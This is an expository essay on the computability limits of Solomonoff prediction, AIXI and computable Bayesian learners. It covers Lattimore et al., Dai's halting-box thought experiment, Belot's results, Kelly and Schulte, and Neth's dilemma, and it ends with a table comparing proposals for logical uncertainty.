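Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011), in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, consider a stream that lists programs, each followed by the first bit of its output. Every listed program produces an output, but the choice of programs need not follow any rule. They prove that the rescaled mixture's probability for the correct output bit tends to 1. The same result holds for a stream of sentences that PA proves or refutes, each followed by a 1 or a 0 respectively, because a program can find every answer by searching through all possible proofs,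 and the search always ends.

The mixture succeeds here however long the proofs are, because it is logically omniscient about programs, as AIXI is.

Another encoding lists all sentences in a fixed order and gives each one a bit, which is 1 if the sentence is a theorem of PA and 0 if it isn't. A program that searches for proofs can predict the 1s but not the 0s, because its search never ends when there is no proof. Lattimore and colleagues suspect that their guarantee fails for predictors that sometimes search forever, but leave the question open.

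The mixture nevertheless predicts this stream well on average. Suppose a program contains the number of theorems among the first million sentences, which takes 20 bits. The program can search for proofs until it has found that many theorems, and none of the remaining sentences is a theorem. The mixture's total penalty on the first million bits is therefore at most 20 bits plus the length of the program's other instructions, compared with a million bits for giving each bit probability 1/2.

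| What the stream contains | What the rescaled mixture is known to learn |
|---|---|
| The results of one endless test, such as Goldbach's | Every later bit |
| Sentences that PA proves or refutes, each followed by the answer | The answers |
| One bit for every sentence, showing whether it is a theorem | Parts that follow a computable rule, with a small total penalty on the rest |
| One bit for every sentence, showing whether it is true | Parts that follow a computable rule |

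### A proposal its author withdrew

These guarantees are easy to overestimate. The LessWrong post *Using the universal prior for logical uncertainty (retracted)* (cousin_it, 2018) proposed using the Solomonoff mixture to assign probabilities to unproved sentences. A program would search for proofs in PA, shortest first. The agent would condition the mixture on bit N being 1 if the program proved sentence number N, and on bit N being 0 if the program refuted it. The probabilities of the other bits would be the agent's beliefs about the sentences still open. The post predicted that the mixture would pick up every computable regularity among the bits, for example that B is provable whenever A and "if A then B" are.

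Kosoy asked for a proof. She pointed out that the theorem by Lattimore et al. is about predicting a bit after seeing all the earlier ones. Suppose a computable rule makes two future bits equal. The theorem implies that, in the long run, an agent that has seen the first bit will predict the second. It doesn't imply that the agent gives both bits the same probability before seeing either, and beliefs about unproved sentences require this agreement.

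cousin_it withdrew the claim and traced it to a mistaken assumption, that if a hypothesis starts with a positive probability and the data always fit it, its probability must tend to 1. A small example shows that this is false. Let the hypothesis be "every even-numbered bit is 0". The agent gives probability 1/2 to a source whose even bits are 0 and whose odd bits are random, and 1/2 to a source whose odd bits are 0 and whose even bits are random. The data are all 0s. After the first 0, the probability of the hypothesis falls to 1/3. After the second it returns to 1/2, and it alternates between these values forever. Before each even bit, the agent gives a 0 a probability of only 2/3.

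The second source keeps its weight because its success on the odd bits offsets its failure to predict the even ones. The Solomonoff mixture avoids this problem in the example because one of its programs prints only 0s. But Garrabrant noted in the discussion that the mixture's success with partial patterns depends on which hypotheses it contains. Suppose the even bits are all 1, the odd bits follow no computable rule, and someone adds a hypothesis that predicts the odd bits correctly. Each odd bit doubles this hypothesis's weight relative to one that treats the odd bits as coin tosses. After four odd bits its relative weight has grown 16-fold, so it can give the next even bit a 90% chance of being 0, which divides its weight by 10, and still have gained overall. It can repeat this forever. In logical induction, a trader who knows the odd bits can't keep the price of the even ones wrong, because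 another trader profits by correcting it.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer and cryptographer, raised a different problem. A short program could search for proofs of up to 10¹⁰⁰ symbols and toss a coin for every sentence the search leaves undecided. It would fit every bit the agent could ever learn from its own search, so programs of this type would end up with nearly all the weight. The agent would then be certain about everything within reach of the long search and would give 1/2 to everything beyond it, even to a claim that a digit of π has a particular value, where 1/10 would be sensible.

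The post also dismissed many sentences that PA leaves undecided as "basically hallucinations" whose probabilities don't matter. This is too hasty for conjectures like Goldbach's, because if PA can't settle the conjecture, it is true, and every even number anyone tests will confirm it.

### The aliens' black box

The second alleged loss is about the world rather than mathematics. Dai (2005), in *is induction unformalizable?*, imagined aliens who offer to sell black boxes that solve the halting problem, one query per hour. Scientists test a free sample in every way they can and find no mistake, and many people are ready to buy. But the artificial intelligence that protects Earth from fraud has a prior over programs, which gives probability 0 to the existence of such a box. It therefore concludes that the sample has been right by chance and forbids the sale. Dai concluded that a prior over programs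 leaves out part of human induction, since enough evidence could convince people that an uncomputable phenomenon exists.

In a discussion that Dai (2009) started with *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution*, Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that the Solomonoff mixture only has to compete with every computable way of reasoning about the universe, including reasoning about uncomputable things. The universe itself doesn't have to be computable. If a program of 1,000 bits could reproduce the scientists' forecasts, the mixture's total penalty would exceed theirs by at most 1,000 bits, whatever is inside the box.

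The reply is right about forecasts, and the story is also wrong about what the artificial intelligence would conclude. Any record of successful tests covers only finitely many programs, and each of them that halts does so after a finite number of steps. The record would therefore fit a box that runs each program for some enormous fixed number of steps and then stops. Ordinary programs can describe such a box, so the mixture gives it a positive probability and comes to assign a high probability to the sample passing further tests, without attributing its past successes to luck.

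A true halting box would eventually contradict every limited one, but the mixture would adapt with little loss. If the scientists ask about the first million programs in order, the counting trick for theorems works again. The number of those programs that halt can be written in 20 bits, and anyone who knows it can run all the programs together until that many have stopped, knowing that the rest never will.

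Dai pointed out a gap in the reply, which is that a person who consults a halting box is no longer a computable reasoner and might beat the mixture. The bound still holds if the box's answers are part of the mixture's data, because whatever the person calculates from them is then the output of an ordinary program applied to those data. It no longer applies if the person consults the box in private.

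### The digits of Chaitin's number

A variant of the story replaces the box with a sheet of paper. The aliens claim that the paper shows the first thousand binary digits of Chaitin's number, the probability that a program made of random bits will halt. No program much shorter than n bits can print the first n digits of this number, so the mixture can do little better than treat them as coin tosses. People verify a few digits, each taking longer than the last, and they all match. A person would now expect the next digit to match too, but according to the objection, the mixture would still give this a probability of 1/2.

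It would not, because the rule that each later check agrees with the sheet is computable, even though the digits are not. A program can toss coins to produce the sheet and then copy from it to predict the checks. Suppose the instruction to copy takes 20 extra bits. After 30 successful checks, this program is about 1,000 (2¹⁰) times as probable as one that tosses a new coin for every check, and the next check will succeed with probability above 0.999. If the stream went on forever, with each digit followed by its check, every second bit would repeat the one before, and the rescaled mixture would be certain to learn that pattern.

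The agent can't express the claim that the sheet is right about the digits nobody will ever check, because its hypotheses are about observations and these digits make no difference to any observation. A person can state the claim in arithmetic and believe it. This is a loss for anyone who wants an agent to have beliefs about such facts, but it can't affect a bet that somebody will eventually settle.

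### Stronger priors have the same gap

Dai considered giving the agent a prior over programs with a halting oracle, but that prior would give probability 0 to a device that solves the halting problem for those programs. This is the regress of ever stronger oracles again, which *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) also describes. Dai also tried a prior over everything describable in the language of set theory, with less weight on longer descriptions. That prior gives probability 0 to a device that decides the truth of every sentence of set theory, although such a device seems very unlikely but not impossible.

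Dai's later argument covers every precisely defined prior. A simplified version starts with any probability distribution P over strings. For each n, let xₙ be the first string to which P gives a probability below 4⁻ⁿ. A second distribution gives each xₙ a probability of at least 2⁻ⁿ. This is more than 2ⁿ times what P gives it, and the factor grows without limit, so P does not dominate the second distribution. Yet anyone who can define P can define the second distribution in a few more words. Computable models therefore leave out conceivable worlds, but so does any other class with a definable prior, even one defined in a richer language.

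Dai also showed that the bound on forecasts does not limit what an agent loses in bets. One example uses the Busy Beaver number BB(n), which is roughly the longest time that any program of size n runs before it halts. BB(n) grows faster than any computable function. The data are runs of 1s with lengths BB(1), BB(2), BB(4), BB(8) and so on, separated by single 0s. In each round, the agent can take 2⁻¹⁰⁰ dollars or bet on a 0, which pays 1 dollar if a 0 comes next.

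After the first few runs, a person who understands these numbers will always take the small payment, because the next 0 is too far away to be worth waiting for. An agent that uses the mixture sometimes bets instead. For example, when the current run is exactly twice as long as the last one, the mixture assigns 0 a probability above 2⁻¹⁰⁰ because that position is easy to describe. The agent makes such mistakes in every run, so its total loss grows without limit.

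But the loss is tiny on average. Fewer than 2¹⁰⁰ places in each run have descriptions shorter than 100 bits, so the mistakes cost at most roughly a dollar per run, while the payments in a single run soon total far more.

### Computable learners that are not Bayesian

The third alleged loss affects agents that must compute their own probabilities. In *Mechanical learners pay a price for Bayesianism*, Osherson, Stob and Weinstein (1988) constructed a learning problem that both a Bayesian with unlimited computing power and a non-Bayesian computable learner can solve. A computable learner can also behave as a Bayesian on this problem, but no computable learner that does so can solve it.

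A Bayesian has to give a hypothesis probability 0 as soon as the data contradict it. A computer may need a long time to discover the contradiction, and a learner that is allowed to keep a refuted hypothesis for a while can succeed at tasks that a learner required to reject it immediately can't. In *A note on the use of probabilities by mechanical learners*, Martin and Osherson (1995) reached a related conclusion about a learner that must decide whether an endless series of coin tosses belongs to a certain set. With unlimited computing power, the learner can succeed by calculating the probability that the series belongs to the set, given the tosses so far, but a computable learner should not use this method.

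*Mechanical Turkeys* (Belot, 2025) studies the simpler task of guessing the next bit of a computable sequence. A guesser is a program that reads the bits so far and outputs a 0 or a 1, though it may run forever on some inputs without outputting anything. It learns a sequence if it outputs the right bit all but finitely many times.

A guesser can do much better on some sequences if it is allowed to run forever without answering on others. Call a sequence self-describing if it begins with k zeros followed by a 1, and program number k prints the whole sequence. A guesser can guess 0 until the first 1 appears, count the zeros, and then run program k to get the rest of its guesses. It makes one mistake on every self-describing sequence. On other data it may run forever, because program k may never print anything.

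No guesser that always answers can learn all these sequences. Given such a guesser, we can build a sequence for each k that starts with k 0s and a 1, and in which every later bit is the opposite of the guesser's prediction. Because a program can refer to its own code, there is some k for which program k prints the sequence built for k. That sequence is self-describing, and the guesser is wrong about every bit after the first 1.

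Belot proves that a computable Bayesian agent has the same limitation if learning means that its probability for the correct next bit tends to 1. A program could turn such an agent into a guesser that always answers, by guessing 0 when the agent's probability for a 0 is above some threshold, such as 0.7, and 1 when it is below. The program can always determine whether the probability is above or below the threshold if the agent's probabilities never equal it exactly, and Belot shows that such a threshold exists.

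### Imitation at the price of confidence

The result changes if the correct bit only has to be more likely than not. Belot proves that for every guesser, some computable prior favours exactly the bits that the guesser guesses. To calculate the prior's probability for a 0, a program starts at 1/2 and runs the guesser. If the guesser answers "0" after k steps, the program adds 10^(−k−1), and if it answers "1", the program subtracts the same amount. For k = 5, the probability is 0.500001 or 0.499999. If the guesser never answers, the probability stays at 1/2. The prior is computable because later answers change the probability less, so about nine steps of the guesser are enough to find it to nine decimal places.

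An agent with this prior can be right about every bit from some point on and still gain almost nothing. It will never pay 51 cents for a bet that returns 1 dollar if the next bit is a 0. Any computable prior that favours the correct bits of every self-describing sequence in the long run has this problem to some degree. For any margin above zero, there is a self-describing sequence on which its probabilities come within that margin of 1/2 infinitely often.

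Data from nature doesn't start with the number of the right program, as self-describing sequences do. But a similar pattern appears with ordinary sequences if the standard is the share of wrong guesses. In 1975 Karlis Podnieks showed that one guesser's error rate tends to 0 on every computable sequence. After n bits it runs all programs numbered up to log₂ n and follows the first one that reproduces the data and prints another bit. Each wrong guess permanently rules out a program, so the guesser can make only about 20 wrong guesses in a million bits. It may also fail to answer at first, and for a sequence that only program 100 prints, this can last for 2¹⁰⁰ bits.

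A computable Bayesian can imitate this guesser too. Putnam's diagonal argument still gives a computable sequence on which the agent favours the correct bit almost every time but never assigns it a probability above 0.51.

### Knowledge that a prior has to ignore

The agent may also have to leave something it knows out of its prior. A Bayesian agent that is certain its data come from a program would normally give probability 1 to the set of computable sequences. Belot proves that no computable prior that gives this set probability 1 can favour the correct bits of every self-describing sequence in the long run.

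There are only countably many computable sequences, so such a prior divides all its probability among the sequences on a list. It also has to give every finite string a positive probability, since any string could be the start of the data. Every string therefore has some continuation after which the agent favours a particular next bit. An opponent can search for such a continuation, add the opposite bit, and repeat this forever. If the opponent begins with k 0s and a 1, then by self-reference there is again a k for which program k prints the resulting sequence. The agent then makes infinitely many mistakes on a self-describing sequence.

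The agent has to choose between a prior that reflects what it knows and one that lets it learn more. Belot expects that no computable prior that gives probability 1 to the set of computable sequences has an error rate that tends to 0 on all of them, but the question is still open.

### Testing a theory that no program can apply

Kelly and Schulte (1995) proved in *The Computable Testability of Theories Making Uncomputable Predictions* that a computer can test even some theories whose predictions it can't compute. By their standard, a method refutes a theory with certainty if it eventually rejects the theory when the theory is false and never rejects it when the theory is true.

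A better version of the aliens' box gives a simple example. For each program, it reports the number of steps after which the program halts, or 0 if it never halts. The theory is that every report is correct. A computer can check a report of 50 by running the program for 50 steps. It can check the reports of 0 by running those programs in parallel and rejecting the theory if one of them halts. The computer will eventually detect any false report, although no program can compute all the correct reports in advance. Kelly and Schulte construct a more extreme theory, whose predictions are not even definable in arithmetic but which a computer can still refute with certainty.

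The method works only if each observation can contain an arbitrarily large number. Kelly and Schulte prove that if each observation has finitely many possible outcomes, and a theory always predicts exactly one of them, then the theory's predictions are computable if a computer can refute it with certainty. Dai's original box answers only yes or no, so a false "it halts" might never be detected, because the program could always halt later.

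A computable Bayesian can't give the theory about the better box any positive probability. If it did, enough reports matching the theory would raise that probability above 1/2. A program could then find each later report by picking the outcome with probability above 1/2, which would make the theory's predictions computable, and they aren't. So the agent has to rule the theory out from the start, while a simple testing program can keep it until a report contradicts it.

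More computing power doesn't fully close this gap. Kelly and Schulte show that even highly idealized Bayesians can't match the reliability of some computable methods, because a Bayesian must react to a contradiction at once. If the box wrongly reports 0 for a program that halts after 10¹⁰⁰ steps, the theory's probability has to drop to 0 immediately. The testing program doesn't have to reject the theory until it has run that program long enough to see it halt. Logical inductors allow the same delay, since a refuted sentence can keep a positive probability until the refutation is found.

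## When is a belief usable?

A program that tests a theory can keep it until a contradiction turns up, but an agent that must accept or refuse an offer today can't wait. Suppose a ticket costs 40 cents and pays 1 dollar if a certain sentence of arithmetic is true. The agent should buy the ticket if it assigns the sentence a probability above 0.4, but a program is still computing that probability. The agent's options depend on what it knows about the program's estimates.

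| Grade of the probability | Guesses so far | What the agent can conclude today |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetically definable | Perhaps none that will converge | Nothing |
| Limit computable | 0.5, 0.9, 0.1 | Nothing about the final value |
| Lower semicomputable | 0.1, 0.3, 0.45 | The probability is at least 0.45, so it should buy |
| Computable | 0.5 ± 0.3, 0.3 ± 0.15, 0.33 ± 0.05 | The probability is between 0.28 and 0.38, so it should refuse |

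In the limit computable case, the first two guesses favour buying and the third favours refusing. The agent knows that the guesses will settle down, but not when, so every final value from 0 to 1 is still possible, and would be even after a million more guesses of 0.1.

If the guesses can only rise, the agent can safely buy once one passes 0.4. But it can never safely refuse, because a guess of 0.35 might later rise to 0.45.

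An error bound allows the agent to do either. The only difficult case is a probability of exactly 0.4, because it equals the price and no error margin can separate the two. The agent can then stop once the margin is 0.01, because neither choice can cost it more than 2 cents on average.

No program can supply guesses that only rise, or guesses with error bounds, for a coherent probability on all the sentences of arithmetic. An agent with such a probability has to use guesses that can go up and down, such as 0.5, then 0.9, then 0.1, without knowing how far off each one is.

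### Convergence without a rate

Mercier and colleagues consider a limit computable probability useless to finite reasoners because its approximations come with no error bound at any stage. For beings like us, they write, "a miss here is as good as a mile". Collecting evidence doesn't help, because a conditional probability is a ratio of two limit computable numbers and also lacks an error bound.

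Mercier and colleagues answer the objection that scientists constantly rely on methods that are exact only in the long run. They reply that large-sample statistics comes with rates of convergence. For example, the share of heads in a series of tosses equals the coin's bias only in the limit, but after 10,000 independent tosses it is within 0.02 of the bias with probability above 99.9%, and four times as many tosses halve the margin. A scientist can therefore work out beforehand how many tosses are enough, whereas nobody can work out how many steps are enough for a program that only converges in the limit.

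Calling such a guess useless is a little too strong. An agent might notice that similar calculations have nearly always settled within a million steps, and so put some trust in a guess that has been stable for longer than that. But this trust comes entirely from experience with calculations, not from the proof of convergence. A theory would have to explain how much trust is reasonable. Logical induction is an attempt at such a theory, but its guarantees hold only in the long run.

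Whether an agent can use a belief depends on the program that produces guesses of its probability, not just on the probability they approach. Two programs can converge to the same probability while one gives far better early guesses.

### The levels of Solomonoff prediction and AIXI

Leike and Hutter are more lenient and require only that an ideal be limit computable. They used the arithmetical hierarchy to work out which versions of the Solomonoff mixture and AIXI meet this requirement. In the hierarchy, Δ₁ means computable, Σ₁ means lower semicomputable and Δ₂ means limit computable. A program needs a halting oracle to approach a Π₂ quantity from above or to compute a Δ₃ quantity in the limit. Computing a Δ₄ quantity in the limit requires an oracle one level stronger.

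| Version of the Solomonoff mixture | Probability of a string | Prediction of the next bit |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Σ₁ | Δ₂ |
| Rescaled so that probabilities add up to 1 | Δ₂ | Δ₂ |
| Without the programs that stop printing | Π₂ | Δ₃ |
| Without those programs, and rescaled | Δ₃ | Δ₃ |

The last two versions are harder because they depend on which programs print forever, and no finite run can confirm that a program will. Leike and Hutter prove that none of these levels can be lowered, although for the last two versions the proof covers only certain programming languages. The rescaled mixture in the second row predicts as well as the standard one, so an agent can have probabilities that add up to 1 and are still in Δ₂.

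For AIXI, the level depends on how the agent counts future rewards and on whether it has to find the very best action.

| Agent | Best policy | Policy within ε of the best |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI as first defined, with an infinite future | Δ₄ | Δ₃ |
| AIXI with a fixed lifetime | Δ₃ | Δ₂ |
| AIXI with an infinite future, counting every reward it receives | Δ₃ | Δ₂ |
| An agent that knows its environment, which is computable and never ends | Δ₂ | Δ₁ |

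Accepting a policy within ε of the best lowers the level by one, because the agent no longer has to find out whether two actions are exactly tied. The original definition counts only rewards in futures that never end, which puts it one level higher than the revised definition and can also lead to bad choices. Suppose action A gives a reward of 1 and the environment then stops, while action B gives a reward of 0.01 and the environment continues forever without further rewards. The original definition chooses B. The revised definition counts every reward, so it chooses A, and it makes near-optimal AIXI limit computable.

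The levels for AIXI are upper bounds, and some of the true levels may be lower. Leike and Hutter prove that under the original definition, with an infinite future and certain programming languages, even near-optimal AIXI is not limit computable. They also prove that exactly optimal AIXI is never computable. If it were, a program could simulate the agent and give it reward 0 as long as it acted as predicted, but reward 1 at every step after its first departure. AIXI would learn to expect almost no reward from its usual behaviour. The hypothesis describing this program would keep at least its initial weight, so departing would eventually have a higher expected reward. AIXI would then depart from its own policy, which is a contradiction.

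The near-optimal versions do not solve the ticket problem, because ε describes the policy that the program's answers converge to, not its current answer. If the program's output changes from "buy" to "refuse" and back to "buy", the agent can't tell which answer is within ε of the best.

The same is true of a limit computable agent that Leike and Hutter based on Lattimore's BayesExp. It explores when it expects to learn enough about its environment, and otherwise follows a near-optimal AIXI policy. With suitable discounting of future rewards, its average shortfall tends to 0 in every computable environment, but only if the agent follows the limiting policy from the start.

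Some of AIXI's values behave like the rising guesses. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) considers hypotheses that may stop making predictions, and assigns the missing probability to the worst possible futures. For suitable utility functions that are never negative, a program can then approach the value of the best policy from below. The agent may at some point know that it could achieve at least 0.45. But to choose between two actions, it has to compare two estimates that may both still be rising, and the lower one may overtake the higher. The result therefore doesn't directly improve on the limit computable version of near-optimal AIXI.

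### Neth's dilemma

The Solomonoff mixture is uncomputable, so a program can only approximate it. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, argues that these approximations lack a property that the mixture's defenders rely on.

They need the property because the mixture depends on the choice of programming language. In one language the program for "0s forever" may be shorter than the program for "ten 0s, then 1s forever", and in another it may be longer. After ten 0s, the two mixtures can make opposite predictions. Defenders reply that such differences disappear with enough data. Any two Solomonoff mixtures dominate each other, so they give probability 0 to the same events. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that when this holds, each mixture assigns probability 1 to their predictions converging.

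This reply fails for approximations. Neth argues that an approximation must be a computable prior for an agent to use it, and by Putnam's argument, every computable prior gives probability 0 to some computable sequence. That sequence can differ between approximations.

In a toy example, one prior gives probability 1/2 to a fair coin and 1/2 to 0s forever, while another is certain that the coin is fair. If the data are all 0s, the first prior's probability that the next bit is 0 tends to 1, while the second's stays at 1/2. Their probabilities that every bit will be 0 start 1/2 apart and end up almost 1 apart. A serious approximation would learn the 0s, but it would miss some other computable sequence that a different approximation might learn.

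Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart proved a general version in 2018. If one prior gives positive probability to an event that another rules out, the first also gives positive probability to their disagreement approaching its maximum as they see the same data. We could prevent this by accepting only approximations that rule out the same events. But they would then all miss the same computable sequences, and the mixture was meant to learn every computable pattern.

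Defenders therefore have to choose between a prior that learns every computable pattern and eventually converges with rival priors, and one that an agent can compute. Neth adds that this is no problem for subjective Bayesians, who accept that a prior reflects personal assumptions and don't expect all reasonable people to agree.

Neth argues that a physical agent can probably represent and act on only a computable prior. This counts against the reply that the agent's real beliefs are the uncomputable ones and approximations are only tools for reporting them, because it is unclear what would make the uncomputable prior the agent's own. Letting a program improve the approximation over time does not give the agent an uncomputable prior, because the whole process is still a computable one.

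A better reply is to stop requiring that a predictor learn every computable pattern. A program can list all forecasting programs that run in polynomial time, together with their time limits, as in logical induction, and average their forecasts. Any two such averages that give every forecaster a positive weight assign probability zero to the same events, so they converge in the sense of Blackwell and Dubins. They can miss patterns that take more than polynomial time to compute. Neth would count this restriction as a substantive assumption about the world, but the penalty bound for mixtures holds whatever produces the data, so the average does nearly as well as any forecaster in the class even if the assumption is false. The reply gives up universality in the original sense, and the early predictions still depend on the weights.

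### Why "computable" and "polynomial time" can be cheap

Computability is also too weak a standard on its own. An agent that gives every sentence probability 1/2 can compute its beliefs without error, but it would pay 40 cents for the ticket on 1 + 1 = 3. An error bound limits how far a guess can be from the agent's ideal probability, but that probability can itself be silly.

A time limit on each guess adds little. If a program's guesses converge to some probability, a second program can run the first for n steps on day n and report its latest guess, or 1/2 if it hasn't produced one. The second program's guesses have the same limit and take roughly n steps each. So every limit computable probability, including those that Mercier and colleagues consider useless, is the limit of guesses that a program can produce in polynomial time.

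A slow learner can similarly postpone its calculations, which Kosoy and Pathak call Pitt's delaying trick. Suppose a learner needs 2ⁿ steps to process n observations, and then loses 1/√n per round compared with its benchmark. The delayed version uses only the first log₂ T observations at round T, so it needs about T steps.

The delayed learner still formally runs in polynomial time, but after a million rounds it has used 20 observations and loses about 0.22 per round, while the original would lose 0.001. To get its loss down to 0.1, the delayed learner needs 100 observations, which takes 2¹⁰⁰ rounds, or about 10³⁰.

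Kosoy and Pathak's definition of an efficient learner rules this out by limiting regret. Apart from a factor that depends on the size of the problem, the average loss must fall at least as fast as T^(−α) for some fixed α above 0. If α is 1/2 and the factor is 1, the average loss reaches 0.1 after 100 rounds. But the definition also allows an α of 0.01, for which this takes 10¹⁰⁰ rounds. Their learner for robust bandits has an α of about 1/2, though its regret also grows with the number of dimensions.

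### What a stronger standard would require

A stronger standard would have to specify how many steps an answer takes and how much the agent can lose by acting on it at that point. It would also need a benchmark that programs can approach. Distance from a coherent probability would not work, because every program is wrong by at least 1/2 about some sentence. The benchmark must also rule out an agent that assigns probability 1/2 to every sentence.

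Simple mixtures show that such guarantees are possible. Suppose an agent faces a series of yes-or-no questions about calculations, and learns each answer before the next question. It averages the forecasts of 1,024 programs, weighting them equally at first and updating the weights by Bayes' theorem. After every question, its total penalty is at most log₂ 1,024, or 10 bits, above that of the best program. The computation required is that of running the 1,024 programs. An agent that always answers 1/2 has no such guarantee. After 1,000 questions its penalty is 1,000 bits, even if one of the programs has a penalty of only 100 bits.

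But this guarantee is only as good as the best program on the list, and it doesn't ensure that any particular bet is a good one. The agent could incur the whole 10 bits on the first question by giving the correct answer a probability of only 1/1,024. The guarantee also applies only to questions whose answers the agent learns, and it may never learn the answer for a sentence that PA leaves undecided.

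The table compares the main proposals on these points. If no program can carry out a proposal exactly, the guarantee applies to the ideal version, and approximations may lack it. None of the proposals gives a useful guarantee for a single bet made today on an arbitrary sentence of arithmetic.

| Proposal | Language of its beliefs | Computability | Guarantee at a finite time | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
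| Hutter and colleagues' logical prior | Higher-order logic | Not even limit computable | None | No program approaches it |
| Demski's prior | Logical sentences, including arithmetic | Limit computable | None | No general bound for a given accuracy |
| Logical induction | Logical sentences, including arithmetic | Each day's prices computable, their limits only limit computable | None for a given sentence on a given day | Enormous, with no stated bound |
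| Solomonoff mixture | Strings of observations | Predictions limit computable | Total penalty above a hypothesis's by at most its program length | No program computes it exactly |
| Wyeth and colleagues' reflective agents | Strings, including other agents' actions | Limit computable with a suitable oracle | A similar penalty bound for predictions | No program computes them exactly |
| Average of N given forecasting programs | Strings, or questions with answers that arrive in turn | Computable | Total penalty at most log₂ N bits above the best program's | The combined cost of the N programs |
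| AIXItl | Decision programs and proofs about their rewards | Computable | The highest provable claim, not the highest reward | About t × 2ˡ steps per action, after about L² × 2ᴸ steps of preparation |
| Bounded inductive rationality | Recommended options and promised rewards | Computable | None for a given round | Slightly more than the time limit for its hypotheses |
| Kosoy and Pathak's learner for robust bandits | Linear equations for average outcomes | Computable | Total regret of about √T after T rounds | Polynomial time |
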